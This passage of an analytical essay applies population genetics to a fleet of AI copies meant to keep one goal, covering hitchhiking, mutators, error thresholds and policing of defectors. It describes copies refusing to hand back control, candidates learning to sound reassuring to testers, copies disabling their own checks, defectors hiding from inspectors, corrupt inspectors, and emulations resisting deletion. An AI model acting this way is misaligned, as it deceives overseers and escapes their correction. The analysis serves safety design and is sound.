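### Goal content that hitchhikes

Unchecked content can spread much faster if it belongs to a copy that the scheduler favours for some other reason. Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. Suppose a copy that would refuse to hand back control becomes, through an error, 1 percent better at the work the scheduler rewards. If its descendants take over, the refusal spreads with them in about 15 years instead of 5.5 billion. Recombination can separate two such changes in organisms that reproduce sexually, but duplicating whole files keeps them together.

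Neutral changes accumulate at the same average rate, u, with or without hitchhiking. If a better copy takes over the fleet every T generations, its line has had T generations since the last takeover to acquire unchecked changes, and it carries roughly uT of them. So the fleet gains roughly uT changes every T generations, or u per generation. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013) describes the same result for rapidly adapting asexual populations, and adds that these "passenger" mutations become fixed at close to the neutral rate whatever their own effect on fitness.

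The last point weakens a large fleet's protection against slightly disfavoured variants. In the reference fleet, a goal with a 0.1 percent disadvantage almost never takes over by itself. But a copy that has this goal and a 1 percent advantage from something else is still about 0.9 percent ahead of the rest.

Gillespie (2000), in *Genetic drift in an infinite population. The pseudohitchhiking model*, showed that this process can produce random changes that resemble drift but are too abrupt for the usual diffusion equations. He called the process *genetic draft* in another paper that year, *The neutral theory in an infinite population*. It operates even in an infinite population, and in his model harmful changes spread more often as the population grows. In Ohta's theory they spread less often, because drift weakens as Ne rises. The difference matters for a large fleet if its copies keep improving,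 because more copies mean more chances for improvements that carry other changes along.

Operators can cause hitchhiking by choosing releases for capability. Suppose they retrain 1,000 candidates for each release and pick the most capable. If 1 percent of candidates have newly acquired an unwanted disposition that no test covers, and the disposition is unrelated to capability, the chosen candidate has a 1 percent chance of carrying it. Over 100 releases, the chance of this happening at least once is 63 percent. Testing more candidates for capability would not reduce either chance.

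### When the measure itself favours the change

The chance would be higher if the unwanted disposition also helped candidates score well. In their 2025 essay *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal argue that an AI could start with the intended goal and lose it over a series of modifications, because developers select changes using imperfect measures of whether the AI still has that goal.

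Testers might ask each candidate whether it would hand back control. They can only score the answer, so they may prefer a candidate that has learned to sound reassuring over one that would comply but describes its doubts. The preferred candidate becomes the starting point for the next round, where the same test may again favour reassurance over compliance, and each step could be too small to worry anyone.

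This section's title does not use "drift" in the geneticists' sense. *Genetic Drift* illustrates the difference between drift and selection with an urn of coloured balls. If a blindfolded person draws balls without regard to colour, the changes in the proportions of colours are drift. But if the red paint is smoother and the person prefers smooth balls, red becomes more common because they are selecting for it by touch, even though they never see the colours.

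A bias in the direction of drift has a large effect over many releases. Suppose each release moves a disposition one small step in either direction. If both directions are equally likely, the disposition will typically be about 100 steps from the start after 10,000 releases. If the test makes one direction 60 percent likely, the average distance is 2,000 steps. Averaging over a larger fleet would not remove this bias, because the test biases every candidate in the same direction.

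Developers may be able to correct this drift by improving their tests when they see things going wrong, as Boudry and Friederich expect them to do with deception. Eicher's simulations, in which improving evaluators made deceptive beliefs rarer, give this some support. But developers can respond only to a trend they can observe, and a disposition for a situation that has never occurred may not show up in anything they observe.

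The process also requires a supply of modifications, and tests that keep erring in the same direction. If different tests had different faults, many of the steps would cancel out. The reference fleet just duplicates finished files, so it would supply very few modifications. For a fleet that retrains its copies often, we think this process is a more serious danger than neutral drift.

### Comparing copies with a fixed original

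Operators can stop most neutral drift by comparing every stored copy with a fixed original and replacing any that differ. This works even for dispositions that no test covers, because it compares weights rather than behaviour. If operators never update the fleet's weights, these dispositions would then change only when the comparison failed.

Comparing copies with the original can't reveal a bad disposition that the original already had, or show what an unchanged disposition will lead to in new circumstances. For example, if the institution that ran the fleet splits in two, even perfect copies may have to decide which half to obey.

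For copies that learn or that operators retrain, comparing weights is no longer enough, but operators could put the same questions to a copy and to the original. If the answers agreed on a million randomly chosen questions, the operators could be 95 percent confident that the copy and the original would disagree on fewer than about three in a million questions of the same kind. This test gives little evidence about situations unlike any it covered, which is where unchecked dispositions matter.

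Keeping the original fixed also matters. Suppose operators compare each release only with the one before and allow up to 0.1 percent of answers to change. If each release changes a random 0.1 percent, about 63 percent of the answers will have changed at least once after 1,000 releases, although every release passed. Comparing each release with the first would reveal the accumulated change, but it would also flag every deliberate improvement, so the operators would have to decide which differences to accept.

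## Whether copying fidelity would erode

Comparing copies with an original takes computing time, and storing every bit several times takes space. A copy that skipped some of this work would have more resources left for whatever the scheduler rewards. If such copies spread, errors would become more frequent and the waiting times would be shorter than those calculated so far.

### The price of redundancy

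A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* raised this worry with Finnveden. A civilisation that protected everything with the 25-fold redundancy he had calculated would use 96 percent of its storage for redundancy, and might lose to a less careful rival. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need that much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. He also doubted that carelessness would be much of an advantage. Just as cancer reduces an organism's fitness, random errors might split a civilisation into quarrelling groups that a united enemy could defeat.

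The reader then asked whether a civilisation without rivals might accept some risk of drift to get ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden thought a civilisation with modest wants would have enough resources to spare some for safety. He thought one with unlimited wants would care even more about keeping its values, because most of the resources it could ever use are elsewhere in the universe. But he granted that a civilisation could prefer the extra storage if its values discount the future or tolerate the most likely kinds of drift.

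The reply about crucial files works if the fleet starts every copy from one archive, because then only the archive needs heavy protection. If the fleet clones running copies instead, every copy is a crucial file, and its clones may inherit the number of times it stores each bit.

Suppose each copy is a petabyte and the memory has Finnveden's error rate. Three-fold majority voting leaves about 5 × 10^-6 uncorrected errors per copy per day, and five-fold voting leaves about 3 × 10^-16. A copy that switches from five-fold to three-fold voting frees 40 percent of its storage. If storage takes up 1 percent of its budget, and its number of successors is proportional to the budget left for other work, its selective advantage is about 0.004. Its descendants could sweep the reference fleet in about 38 years.

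These copies might all still pursue the original goal, but they would be much more likely to lose it. If one uncorrected error in a billion produces a defecting variant with an advantage of 0.001, the average wait for a takeover is about 5 trillion years with five-fold voting and about 250 years with three-fold voting.

Random errors would rarely produce a skimping variant. With five-fold voting, an uncorrected error occurs in the fleet about once every ten years. If one in a million of those errors weakened the voting, the first successful skimping line would appear after about 1.3 billion years. But an engineer, or an AI redesigning its own storage to save money, could make the same change in an afternoon.

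### Why careless copying costs a lineage so little

In genetics, a *mutator* is a lineage that copies itself less accurately than the others. Selection acts on a mutator only indirectly, because a copy with weaker voting itself works as well as any other. Its lineage is at a disadvantage only when descendants inherit harmful errors.

In a fleet that duplicates whole files, a harmful error stays with the line that carries it and eventually ends that line. The mutator's disadvantage per generation is therefore about equal to the number of extra harmful errors it makes per generation. The severity of each error matters little, because a mild error takes longer to end the line but reaches more descendants first.

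The disadvantage is smaller still in species that reproduce sexually, because recombination soon separates a mutator gene from most of the harmful mutations it has caused. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes an estimate by the geneticist Michael Lynch that the gene's disadvantage equals only the harm its new mutations do in a single generation. If a mutator causes 0.01 extra mutations per generation and each lowers fitness by 1 percent, its disadvantage is about 0.01 without recombination but only 0.0001 with it.

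A copy that drops from five-fold to three-fold voting has a disadvantage of at most 5 × 10^-6, even if every error is fatal. Dropping to three therefore gives a net advantage whenever it saves more than about five parts per million of the copy's budget. Since it cuts storage by 40 percent, this holds if storage takes up more than about one part in 74,000 of the budget.

Selection would prevent a further drop from three to one, because an unprotected petabyte has about 120,000 errors a day and no saving on storage could make up for that.

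### Lynch's drift barrier

Accuracy might be hard to maintain even if redundancy required no extra resources. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, trace the problem to Alfred Sturtevant, who asked in 1937 why selection hasn't reduced the mutation rate to zero, since most mutations are harmful.

Lynch explains the limit on copying accuracy with the *drift barrier*. As copying becomes more accurate, fewer errors remain, so each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Once the benefit falls below about 1/Ne, drift outweighs selection, and a lineage that loses the improvement does about as well as one that keeps it. Random changes damage a repair mechanism more often than they improve it, so accuracy doesn't get much beyond this point.

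In a fleet with an effective population size (Ne) of 10^12, the barrier is at about 10^-12 harmful errors per copy per day:

| Step | Largest possible benefit per generation | Would selection keep it if it were free? | Would selection keep it if it cost 0.1% of the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one stored bit to three | Decisive | Yes | Yes |
| From three to five | 5 × 10^-6 | Yes | No |
| From five to seven | 3 × 10^-16 | No | No |

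Selection alone could never maintain the seven-fold voting that would protect the reference fleet from storage errors for a billion years. The same limit applies to goal-changing errors, whose reference rate is 10^-20. If selection can hold the rate of harmful errors no lower than about 10^-12, it can hold goal-changing errors at 10^-20 only if at most one in 100 million harmful errors changes the goal.

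Comparisons between species support the idea. The review *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that the mutation rate per DNA letter is 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with huge effective populations than in vertebrates, but that the theory may not explain differences among mammals. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) found that the rate of mutations that insert or delete letters is also lower in species with larger effective populations, based on 14 species of bacteria and eukaryotes (*Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*).

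Liu and Zhang dispute that drift sets the limit on copying accuracy. They grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from a single cell so that selection had almost no effect. If yeast copied its DNA as accurately as drift allows, random mutations should nearly always have made copying worse. But of the 44 lines they could compare using one test gene, 19 had a significantly higher mutation rate than the ancestor and 13 had a significantly lower one. Deleting a single gene nearly halved the rate. They estimate that yeast mutates at over 3,000 times the rate the drift barrier would permit, and *E. coli* at about 2,000 times.

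They conclude that selection also pushes mutation rates upwards, partly because some mutations are useful and partly because proofreading and repair take energy and time. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* reports that an unusually accurate strain of *E. coli* can't reach as high a population as usual in dense cultures, possibly because of the energy and time that accuracy takes.

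For the fleet, this dispute is about which limit applies first. If redundancy noticeably lowers fitness, selection removes it long before the drift barrier matters. Even if redundancy barely lowers fitness, the barrier stops selection from maintaining more than five-fold voting.

Copying fidelity can erode even when several safeguards protect it. In DNA copying, according to lecture slides by Sniegowski (2017), the copying enzyme makes about one error in 10^5 letters, proofreading reduces this to one in 10^7, and repair to one in 10^9. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* explains that selection acts on the total error rate, so when one layer improves, the others matter less and can decay. In an AI fleet, if a copy's voting stopped working, a reliable hash check would still catch its errors, so the copy would be at no disadvantage until the hash check failed too.

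### Mutators in Lenski's twelve populations

Mutators have spread despite their disadvantage in Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with *E. coli*. Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported the first cases in 1997. Three of the twelve populations had become mutators by generation 8,500, and six had by generation 50,000. Their mutation rates were typically about 100 times the ancestor's.

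*The LTEE's Changing Mutation Rates* calculates how common mutators should be. The ancestor makes about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation, so a mutator with 100 times that rate makes only 0.05. Many of those do no harm, so the mutator's disadvantage is about 1 percent. Cells become mutators when any of a dozen or so large genes breaks, which happens at a rate of about 10^-6 to 10^-5 per generation. Mutation-selection balance therefore keeps mutators at 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the population.

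Suppose mutators, the bacteria with a broken repair gene, make up 0.05 percent of the population. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next favourable mutation, so that mutation will arise in a mutator about 5 percent of the time. Bacteria in this experiment don't exchange genes, so when a mutator's favourable mutation sweeps through the population, the broken repair gene spreads with it. Over 14 sweeps by favourable mutations, the chance that at least one began in a mutator is just over half.

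A mutator that has become common is hard to displace. At 1 percent of the population, it already has an even chance of producing the next favourable mutation, and at 50 percent the odds are 100 to 1 in its favour.

Copying accuracy can partly return once few improvements are left. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, studied a population in which a broken gene had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two lineages later independently evolved rates 40 to 60 percent lower, which halved the fitness disadvantage of the high mutation rate from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Accuracy may have returned only in part because, according to the LTEE's account, a lineage that halves its mutation rate removes half of the disadvantage but still produces about 50 times as many favourable mutations as one that returns to the original rate.

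In other experiments, mutation rates also fell again, but not necessarily because the original fault was repaired. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* describes bacteria that were adapting to alcohol and whose mutation rates fell quickly while the alcohol concentration stayed constant. The researchers looked for reversals of the mutations that had broken the repair genes and found none, so other mutations had probably compensated. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator* reports near-normal copying accuracy in descendants of a strain that had lost a repair gene altogether.

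Very high mutation rates can also hinder adaptation. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues evolved *E. coli* strains with four different mutation rates for 3,000 generations (*High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, 2018). Modestly raised rates sped up adaptation, but some populations with the highest rate adapted less well, and their mutation rate then dropped sharply.

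But mutators can last a long time where errors do little harm. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, found *E. coli* in mouse guts with up to 1,000 times the normal mutation rate. These lineages persisted alongside more accurate ones for over 1,000 generations, apparently because a typical harmful mutation lowered fitness by 0.01 percent or less.

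This last result is worrying for AI copies because many errors in untested dispositions would have no effect on copying. Mutators, however, can hitchhike only if there are improvements to hitchhike on. A fleet that duplicates a finished, well-adapted file has few improvements left to make, but one whose copies compete to improve resembles Lenski's bacteria.

A small minority of mutators could also produce most of the fleet's errors. A copy with three-fold voting makes about 20 billion times as many errors as one with five-fold voting, so 50 copies with three-fold voting would make as many errors as the rest of a trillion-copy fleet. The fleet's supply of defecting variants would double, but its average redundancy would look unchanged.

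### Eigen's error threshold

If accuracy keeps falling, selection may eventually fail to preserve the original file. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out when this happens in a simple model where one sequence is fitter than all the others, which are equally fit.

Let ε be the chance of an error per bit per generation and L the number of bits. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − ε)^L, or about e^(−εL). If an original leaves σ times as many successors as an altered copy, it leaves σ × e^(−εL) perfect successors for each one that an altered copy leaves. The original sequence persists only if that number is greater than 1, which gives

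L < ln(σ) / ε

Another set of lecture notes (Sniegowski, 2017) gives the limit as an error rate of 1/L. This is the same condition with ln(σ) = 1, which means the original is about 2.7 times as fit as the rest.

A petabyte has 8 × 10^15 bits. If the original has an advantage of 10^-3 over altered copies, σ is 1.001 and ln(σ) is about 0.001. The error rate per bit must then be below 1.25 × 10^-19 a day:

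| Storage | Errors per bit per day | Longest file that selection could preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected memory | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 8 megabytes |
| Three-fold voting | 7 × 10^-22 | 185 petabytes |
| Five-fold voting | 3 × 10^-32 | About 4 trillion petabytes |

Unprotected memory exceeds the limit by a factor of about 100 million. Three-fold voting is below it by a factor of almost 200, and about 99.5 percent of the fleet would still carry the exact original. So if selection reduced redundancy from five-fold to three-fold, the fleet would keep working but produce far more defecting variants than before.

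The threshold also assumes that altered copies leave fewer successors than the original. If they leave as many, ln(σ) is zero and any error rate above zero exceeds the threshold. This is the same neutral drift that affects untested dispositions.

Eigen's model has an infinite population. In a real fleet, the last perfect copies can disappear by chance, and with so many bits, a further copying error will almost never recreate one. A rough calculation suggests that this lowers the limit on the error rate by a fraction of about 1/√(Ns), where N is the number of copies and s is the original's advantage. With an advantage of 10^-3, the reduction is about 0.003 percent for a trillion copies and roughly a third for 10,000. With 1,000 or fewer, selection offers hardly any protection.

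Sniegowski notes that biologists disagree about what the threshold means for extinction, since an infinite population can't die out. Above the threshold, the population in Eigen's model keeps reproducing but scatters across all possible sequences. A fleet meant to preserve a goal would fail if this happened, even if every machine kept running.

The result also depends on the *fitness landscape*, the rule that assigns a fitness to each sequence. In Eigen's landscape, a second error does no further harm. Suppose instead that each error lowers fitness by another 0.1 percent. Large populations then have no sharp threshold, and copies carry more errors on average as the error rate rises. Among a trillion copies, the expected number of perfect ones falls below one at about 0.028 errors per copy per day, 28 times Eigen's limit. The fleet could then repeatedly lose all the copies with the fewest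 errors, a process called *Muller's ratchet*.

A landscape in which most errors are harmless allows even higher error rates. If 99 percent of bit flips had no effect, the limit would be a hundred times higher. These differences could be decisive for a virus close to the threshold, but they matter less here because in all three landscapes unprotected memory, with its 120,000 errors a day, exceeds the limit and three-fold voting stays within it.

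### Survival of the flattest

Errors can also let a less fit design replace a fitter one, if almost any alteration ruins the fitter design but most altered descendants of the less fit one still work. Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*, because on a graph of fitness the winner sits on a broad, low hill and the loser on a narrow peak.

Harris gives a formula for a hill shaped like a bell curve in d dimensions. Its population multiplies in each generation by

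f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the fitness at the top and ν is the square of the ratio between the typical size of a mutation and the width of the hill. Take ten dimensions, with a narrow peak whose fitness is 1.5 and a hill ten times as wide whose fitness is 1. If mutations are a tenth as large as the narrow peak is wide, ν is 0.01 for the peak and 0.0001 for the hill. The population on the peak multiplies by 0.91 and the one on the hill by 0.95, so the hill wins although its best members are a third less fit. Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed the effect.

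With three-fold voting, errors reduce a copy's fitness by at most five parts per million, so tolerating errors can't raise its fitness by more than that. Survival of the flattest would matter for AI copies only if copying were much less accurate, or if the copies often altered themselves. It would then favour goals that survive alteration, which need not be the goals the fleet started with.

### Kowald's failing probes

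Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, applies a related idea to machines that travel between stars and build copies of themselves. He argues that none seem to have reached our solar system because their manufacturing errors build up until they can no longer reproduce.

The argument concerns errors in the tools that build each copy. In a cell, ribosomes build all the proteins, including those in new ribosomes, so a faulty ribosome can build faultier ones. Models from the 1970s found that accuracy below a critical level leads to runaway decline, called *error catastrophe*. Above that level, where living cells are, accuracy settles at a steady value. Kowald stresses that a probe could decline in this way even if no bit in its computers changed, so majority voting on the stored plans would not help.

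In his model, a probe in generation n has a working quality S, and takes T years to build its successors:

S = q^n

T = k / (S − S_d)

He sets q at 0.95, so each generation of probes has 5 percent lower quality than the last. Probes can no longer build copies when their quality, S, falls to a threshold, S_d, of 0.1, which happens after 45 generations. He sets k, the constant that scales building time, at 425, which makes the first building period 500 years. If stars are five light years apart and probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, they take 29,000 years to spread 100 light years and another 114,000 years to spread the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light years.

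Kowald calls this a toy model. The 5 percent is an assumption rather than a measurement, and the result is very sensitive to it. Crossing 100,000 light years in steps of five light years takes 20,000 generations, and probes that lost 0.01 percent per generation would still be working at the end. A fleet that produced a new generation every day would need to keep its losses below about 6 × 10^-12 per generation to last a billion years.

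The assumption that nothing restores lost quality matters even more. Suppose each probe checks its tools against the stored plans and recovers a tenth of the quality its lineage has lost, then loses 5 percent when it builds the next probe. Quality then settles at about 66 percent and never reaches the point of failure. Recovering even one hundredth is enough to prevent failure, though quality would settle at 16 percent and each building period would stretch to about 7,000 years.

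Kowald grants that a stable probe is possible but argues that nobody would build one, because checks take time and extra equipment, and engineers want results within their own lifetimes, which he puts at a few thousand years at most. This argument depends on the builders' motives, so one patient civilisation would be an exception. It is also weak when applied to an institution whose whole aim is to keep one goal for a billion years.

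Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, disputed an older worry that a mutated self-replicating probe might multiply without limit, like a cancer. He argued that a simple checksum might stop any mutated probe from working. He added that filling the galaxy would take about 10^11 replications, whereas a human body undergoes about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

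The checksum doesn't address Kowald's argument, which concerns errors outside the data. The comparison with cancer also fails for the reference fleet, because the fleet would make about 4 × 10^23 copies in a billion years, tens of millions of times the number of cell divisions in a human life.

### Fidelity that copies cannot change

Selection would probably keep copying accurate enough for AI copies to go on working. In the petabyte example, three-fold voting provides that accuracy. With that level of protection, the rate of goal changes would fall to the reference rate of 10^-20 only if about one error in 500 trillion changed the goal. Any further protection has to come from the system's design.

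Designers can prevent skimping by removing the conditions that selection depends on. If the storage hardware does the voting for every copy, copies have no setting that could vary. If every new copy starts from the archive, a copy that has turned off its own checks doesn't pass that change on. The scheduler can also return any storage a copy saves to the common pool, so that skimping brings no advantage. Other copies could also enforce the checks, but then the enforcing copies need protection too.

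Such rules don't stop the operators from cutting costs themselves. An operator who reduced the voting from seven-fold to five-fold would save more than a quarter of the fleet's storage and see about one extra error per decade among a trillion copies. That error would probably do nothing noticeable, so the cut would seem safe. Selection can respond only to errors that have already done harm, but a designer can calculate what the extra redundancy would prevent over a billion years and decide to keep it.

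## Whether policing keeps defectors rare

Error correction reduces the number of defecting variants that arise, and *policing* deals with those that still do. The rest of the fleet finds and deletes defecting copies, or the scheduler refuses to duplicate them. This can make a variant die out when it would otherwise have spread.

Suppose a variant has a copying advantage a. Each day, inspectors have a chance q of detecting any given defecting copy, and a detected copy loses a share L of its successors. The net selection coefficient is then approximately

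s = a − q × L

Policing breaks even when q = a/L. If inspectors delete a detected copy before the scheduler duplicates it, L is 1. The last column of the table assumes deletion, and inspectors who each examine one copy a day and recognise one defector in ten:

| Copying advantage (a) | Break-even detection per day, with deletion | Break-even detection per day, with half the successors lost | Share of the fleet needed as inspectors |
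|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | All of it |

The outcome changes abruptly at the break-even detection rate. Without policing, the average wait in the reference fleet for a takeover by a variant with an advantage of 0.001 is 137 million years. Detection at nine-tenths of the break-even rate makes the wait only ten times as long. At twice the break-even rate, the variant's advantage s becomes −0.001, and a new variant's chance of taking over is 10^(−869 million), compared with 1 in 500 without policing.

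If the inspectors are copies from the fleet, detection also depends on how many loyal copies are left. Suppose the detection rate is twice the break-even rate when defectors are rare, and falls in proportion as they replace loyal inspectors. It then drops below break-even once defectors make up more than half the fleet. Policing would hold down a variant that started as one copy, but it would not remove one that a faulty release had put on 60 percent of the machines.

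### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

Evolution has produced policing inside genomes. A mouse has two copies of each chromosome and normally passes a given copy to half its offspring. A *selfish genetic element* is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission even though it harms the animals that carry it.

One example is the *t haplotype*, a block of 30 to 40 million DNA letters on chromosome 17 of house mice. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, a poison-antidote system then impairs the tails of only the sperm that lack the block. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that 89.7 percent of 175 offspring inherited the block when the father was the carrier, compared with 51.8 percent of 203 when the mother was. *Genomic resources for wild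 populations of the house mouse* notes that embryos with two copies die in the womb.

Averaged over both sexes, a carrier passes the block to about 70 percent of its offspring instead of 50. The block could therefore spread while it is rare, even if carriers had up to 28 percent fewer offspring than other mice.

*Segregation Distorter*, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, kills sperm that carry a particular stretch of repeated DNA on the matching chromosome. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed a chromosome carrying it into 90 strains of flies from North Carolina. Males without suppressors passed that chromosome to all their offspring. Yet fewer than 10 percent of chromosomes in any wild population carry *Segregation Distorter*.

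All but two of the 90 strains appeared to have a sensitive target. But 74 of those 88 reduced the distorter's transmission below 90 percent, which the researchers took as a sign of suppressors elsewhere in the genome. (Their abstract gives a lower count, 52 of the 90.) Suppression also helped the flies, since males with the distorter averaged 225 offspring if they carried one strong suppressor and 104 if they did not.

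### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh had explained in 1971 why such suppressors should be common. A selfish element reduces its carrier's fitness, which harms most of the carrier's other genes. A mutation in any of these harmed genes will tend to spread if it suppresses the element, and they far outnumber the genes that benefit from the element. Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes" and called the majority within it the "commonwealth".

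Scott and West (2019) modelled this argument in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. Their selfish element, a "trait distorter", gains by pushing an animal's trait, such as the sex ratio of its offspring, away from the value best for the animal. This reduces the animal's fitness by c_trait. A suppressor elsewhere in the genome stops the distortion completely but itself reduces the animal's fitness by c_sup, though only when the distorter is present.

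Suppose every animal carries the distorter and a few also carry the suppressor. The suppressor's share then grows in each generation by a factor of

(1 − c_sup) / (1 − c_trait)

so it spreads if c_sup is less than c_trait. If suppression costs 1 percent and distortion 10 percent, the suppressor goes from one in a million to one in a hundred in about 97 generations. If distortion costs only 2 percent, this takes about 900 generations.

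A weak distorter therefore escapes suppression but does little damage, while a strong one triggers suppression and, in the model, disappears. Selection among distorters tends to favour stronger ones until they are strong enough to be suppressed. Scott and West expect c_sup to be small in practice, because a cell can silence a gene with few resources by destroying its messenger RNA before it produces any protein.

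They also asked how much distortion remains if new distorters keep appearing and each suppressor takes time to arise. Let θ be the share of the genome that gains from the distortion, k the strength of a distorter, and ρ_D and ρ_S the rates per gene at which distorters and suppressors arise. Then

average distortion = kθρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S)

Genome size and the overall mutation rate cancel out because they speed up both sides equally. Scott and West estimate θ at about 0.04 for human genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters. If ρ_D and ρ_S are equal, the average distortion is then about 4 percent of k.

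The model leaves out elements that spread without altering a trait, including Segregation Distorter, so the fly results support Leigh's general idea but don't test this version of it. Sex-ratio distorters fit the model more closely, and in most species with a distorter on the X chromosome, biologists have found suppressors on other chromosomes. Scott and West claim only that strong distortion is not the usual outcome, not that it never evolves.

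### Late suppression and missing suppression

Suppression may come too late to prevent an invasion. *Transposable elements* are stretches of DNA that insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. In the twentieth century one, the P element, entered the fruit fly *D. melanogaster* from a distantly related species and spread worldwide within a few decades. Every wild fly of the species collected after 1980 carries it, according to *The Intricate Evolutionary Balance between Transposable Elements and Their Host*. According to *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans*, biologists discovered the element by crossing wild males with females from laboratory stocks that predated the invasion. Some of the offspring were sterile or had high mutation rates.

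The P element has since spread rapidly through a sister species too. Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016) documented this in *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion*, using 631 strains of that species from three continents.

Flies have a general defence against transposable elements, small RNA molecules that silence them. But *Invasion of the P elements* explains that this defence protects a population from a new element only after the element happens to insert into one of the regions that produce these RNAs and flies with that insertion become common. Until then, a fly's fitness may depend on how well it tolerates the damage.

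In other cases, suppression seems never to have evolved or not to have lasted. The fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has a selfish X chromosome, SR, which is more than a million years old. Males that carry it father only daughters. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, report that studies from the 1940s to the 2010s found no suppressor, although the species can suppress a younger distorter.

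Price and colleagues suggest that an arms race may have made SR, the selfish chromosome, too complicated to suppress. In each round, a suppressor evolves, SR gains a change that defeats it, and the useless suppressor disappears if it harms its carriers. After many rounds, a new suppressor might have to overcome several such changes at once. SR could have accumulated them because it holds more than 2,100 genes in a region that rarely exchanges DNA with other chromosomes. But Price and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this idea, since changes that defeat extinct suppressors no longer do anything and ought to decay.

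The speed of these races varies widely. Over the past two decades, a driver called *Paris* has spread through another fruit fly species across much of Africa, and suppressors have followed within years. Scott and West cite a suppressor of another sex-ratio distorter that reached fixation in about five generations.

Even without suppressors, SR has not taken over. It makes up at most about 30 percent of X chromosomes in any wild population, and its distribution in the United States has hardly changed in 80 years. Something else must hold it back, since in laboratory populations it can spread until there are too few males and the population dies out. Because populations destroyed by selfish elements leave no animals to study, living species make policing look more effective than it is.

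### What carries over to a fleet

When the first defector appears in a fleet of AI copies, every other copy still has the original goal and would lose if the defector took over. This majority is even larger than the one in a genome.

Operators can also install suppression before a defector appears. In genomes this happens only by luck. For example, suppressors of Segregation Distorter are common in some populations that lack the distorter. In experiments with flour beetles, *The impact of local population genetic background* found that a suppressor that was already common could sometimes purge a selfish element. Operators can also design checks that look directly for a changed goal. Suppressors in genomes spread because they prevent a loss of fitness, so suppressors that evolved the same way among AI copies would not target a defector that left copying unharmed.

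But selection would not maintain policing in a fleet the way it does in a genome. A suppressor in a fly protects the fly that carries it, as the 225 offspring show. An inspector that deletes a defector on another machine helps every loyal copy equally, including those that do no inspecting. If inspection takes 0.1 percent of a copy's computing time, a copy that stops inspecting gains a selective advantage of about 0.001, and its descendants could take over the fleet in 151 years. The scheduler can prevent this by assigning inspections itself and giving inspectors extra computing time to cover the work.

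A fleet also can't recover from a completed takeover the way a genome can. When a selfish element reaches fixation, every animal carries it, but a suppressor could still arise in one of their thousands of other genes. An AI copy spreads as a whole, so at fixation no copy with the original goal is left.

Operators must therefore respond during the sweep. In the reference fleet, a successful variant with an advantage of 0.001 takes about 63 years to reach 1 percent of the copies. If operators noticed it then and began testing for defectors and deleting those they found, removing the variant would take about another 63 years if the test detected 0.2 percent of defectors a day, or about seven months if it detected 10 percent a day.

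### Blind spots and corrupt inspectors

These calculations assume that the test can recognise the variant at all. A defector might also have changed in ways that help it hide, or might differ in a way the test doesn't cover. If the inspectors are identical copies of one AI, they will probably all overlook the same things.

Suppose a share β of favoured variants is invisible to every inspector, and policing removes all the rest. The takeover rate is then

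β × 2Nus

If β is one in 1,000, the average wait in the reference fleet rises from 137 million to 137 billion years. With the same β and an error rate of 10^-10, it rises from five days to about 14 years. Adding identical inspectors would not change either figure.

Wild flies have more varied defences. Chang and colleagues concluded that their strains carried several different suppressors on the X chromosome alone, and they suggest that different versions of the distorter may require different suppressors. A fleet could get some of the same benefit from checks that work in unrelated ways, such as testing behaviour and comparing stored weights with the archive. Using different AIs as inspectors would also help, but the operators would have to trust the goals of each one.

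Inspectors can also defect. Suppose 1 percent of copies are inspectors, and each inspects its own successors. One new defector in a hundred will then be an inspector that can approve all its descendants, so even a perfect test would lengthen the wait for a successful defector only a hundredfold. Assigning inspectors at random removes most of this risk, because a single corrupt inspector among ten billion would almost never be assigned one of its relatives.

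### Shulman's superorganisms and Hanson's reply

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses the use of copies as police. The copies are *emulations*, software models of human brains that could do almost any mental work a person can. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

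He expects competition to favour such groups. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist this. If wages had fallen to the price of an emulation's hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

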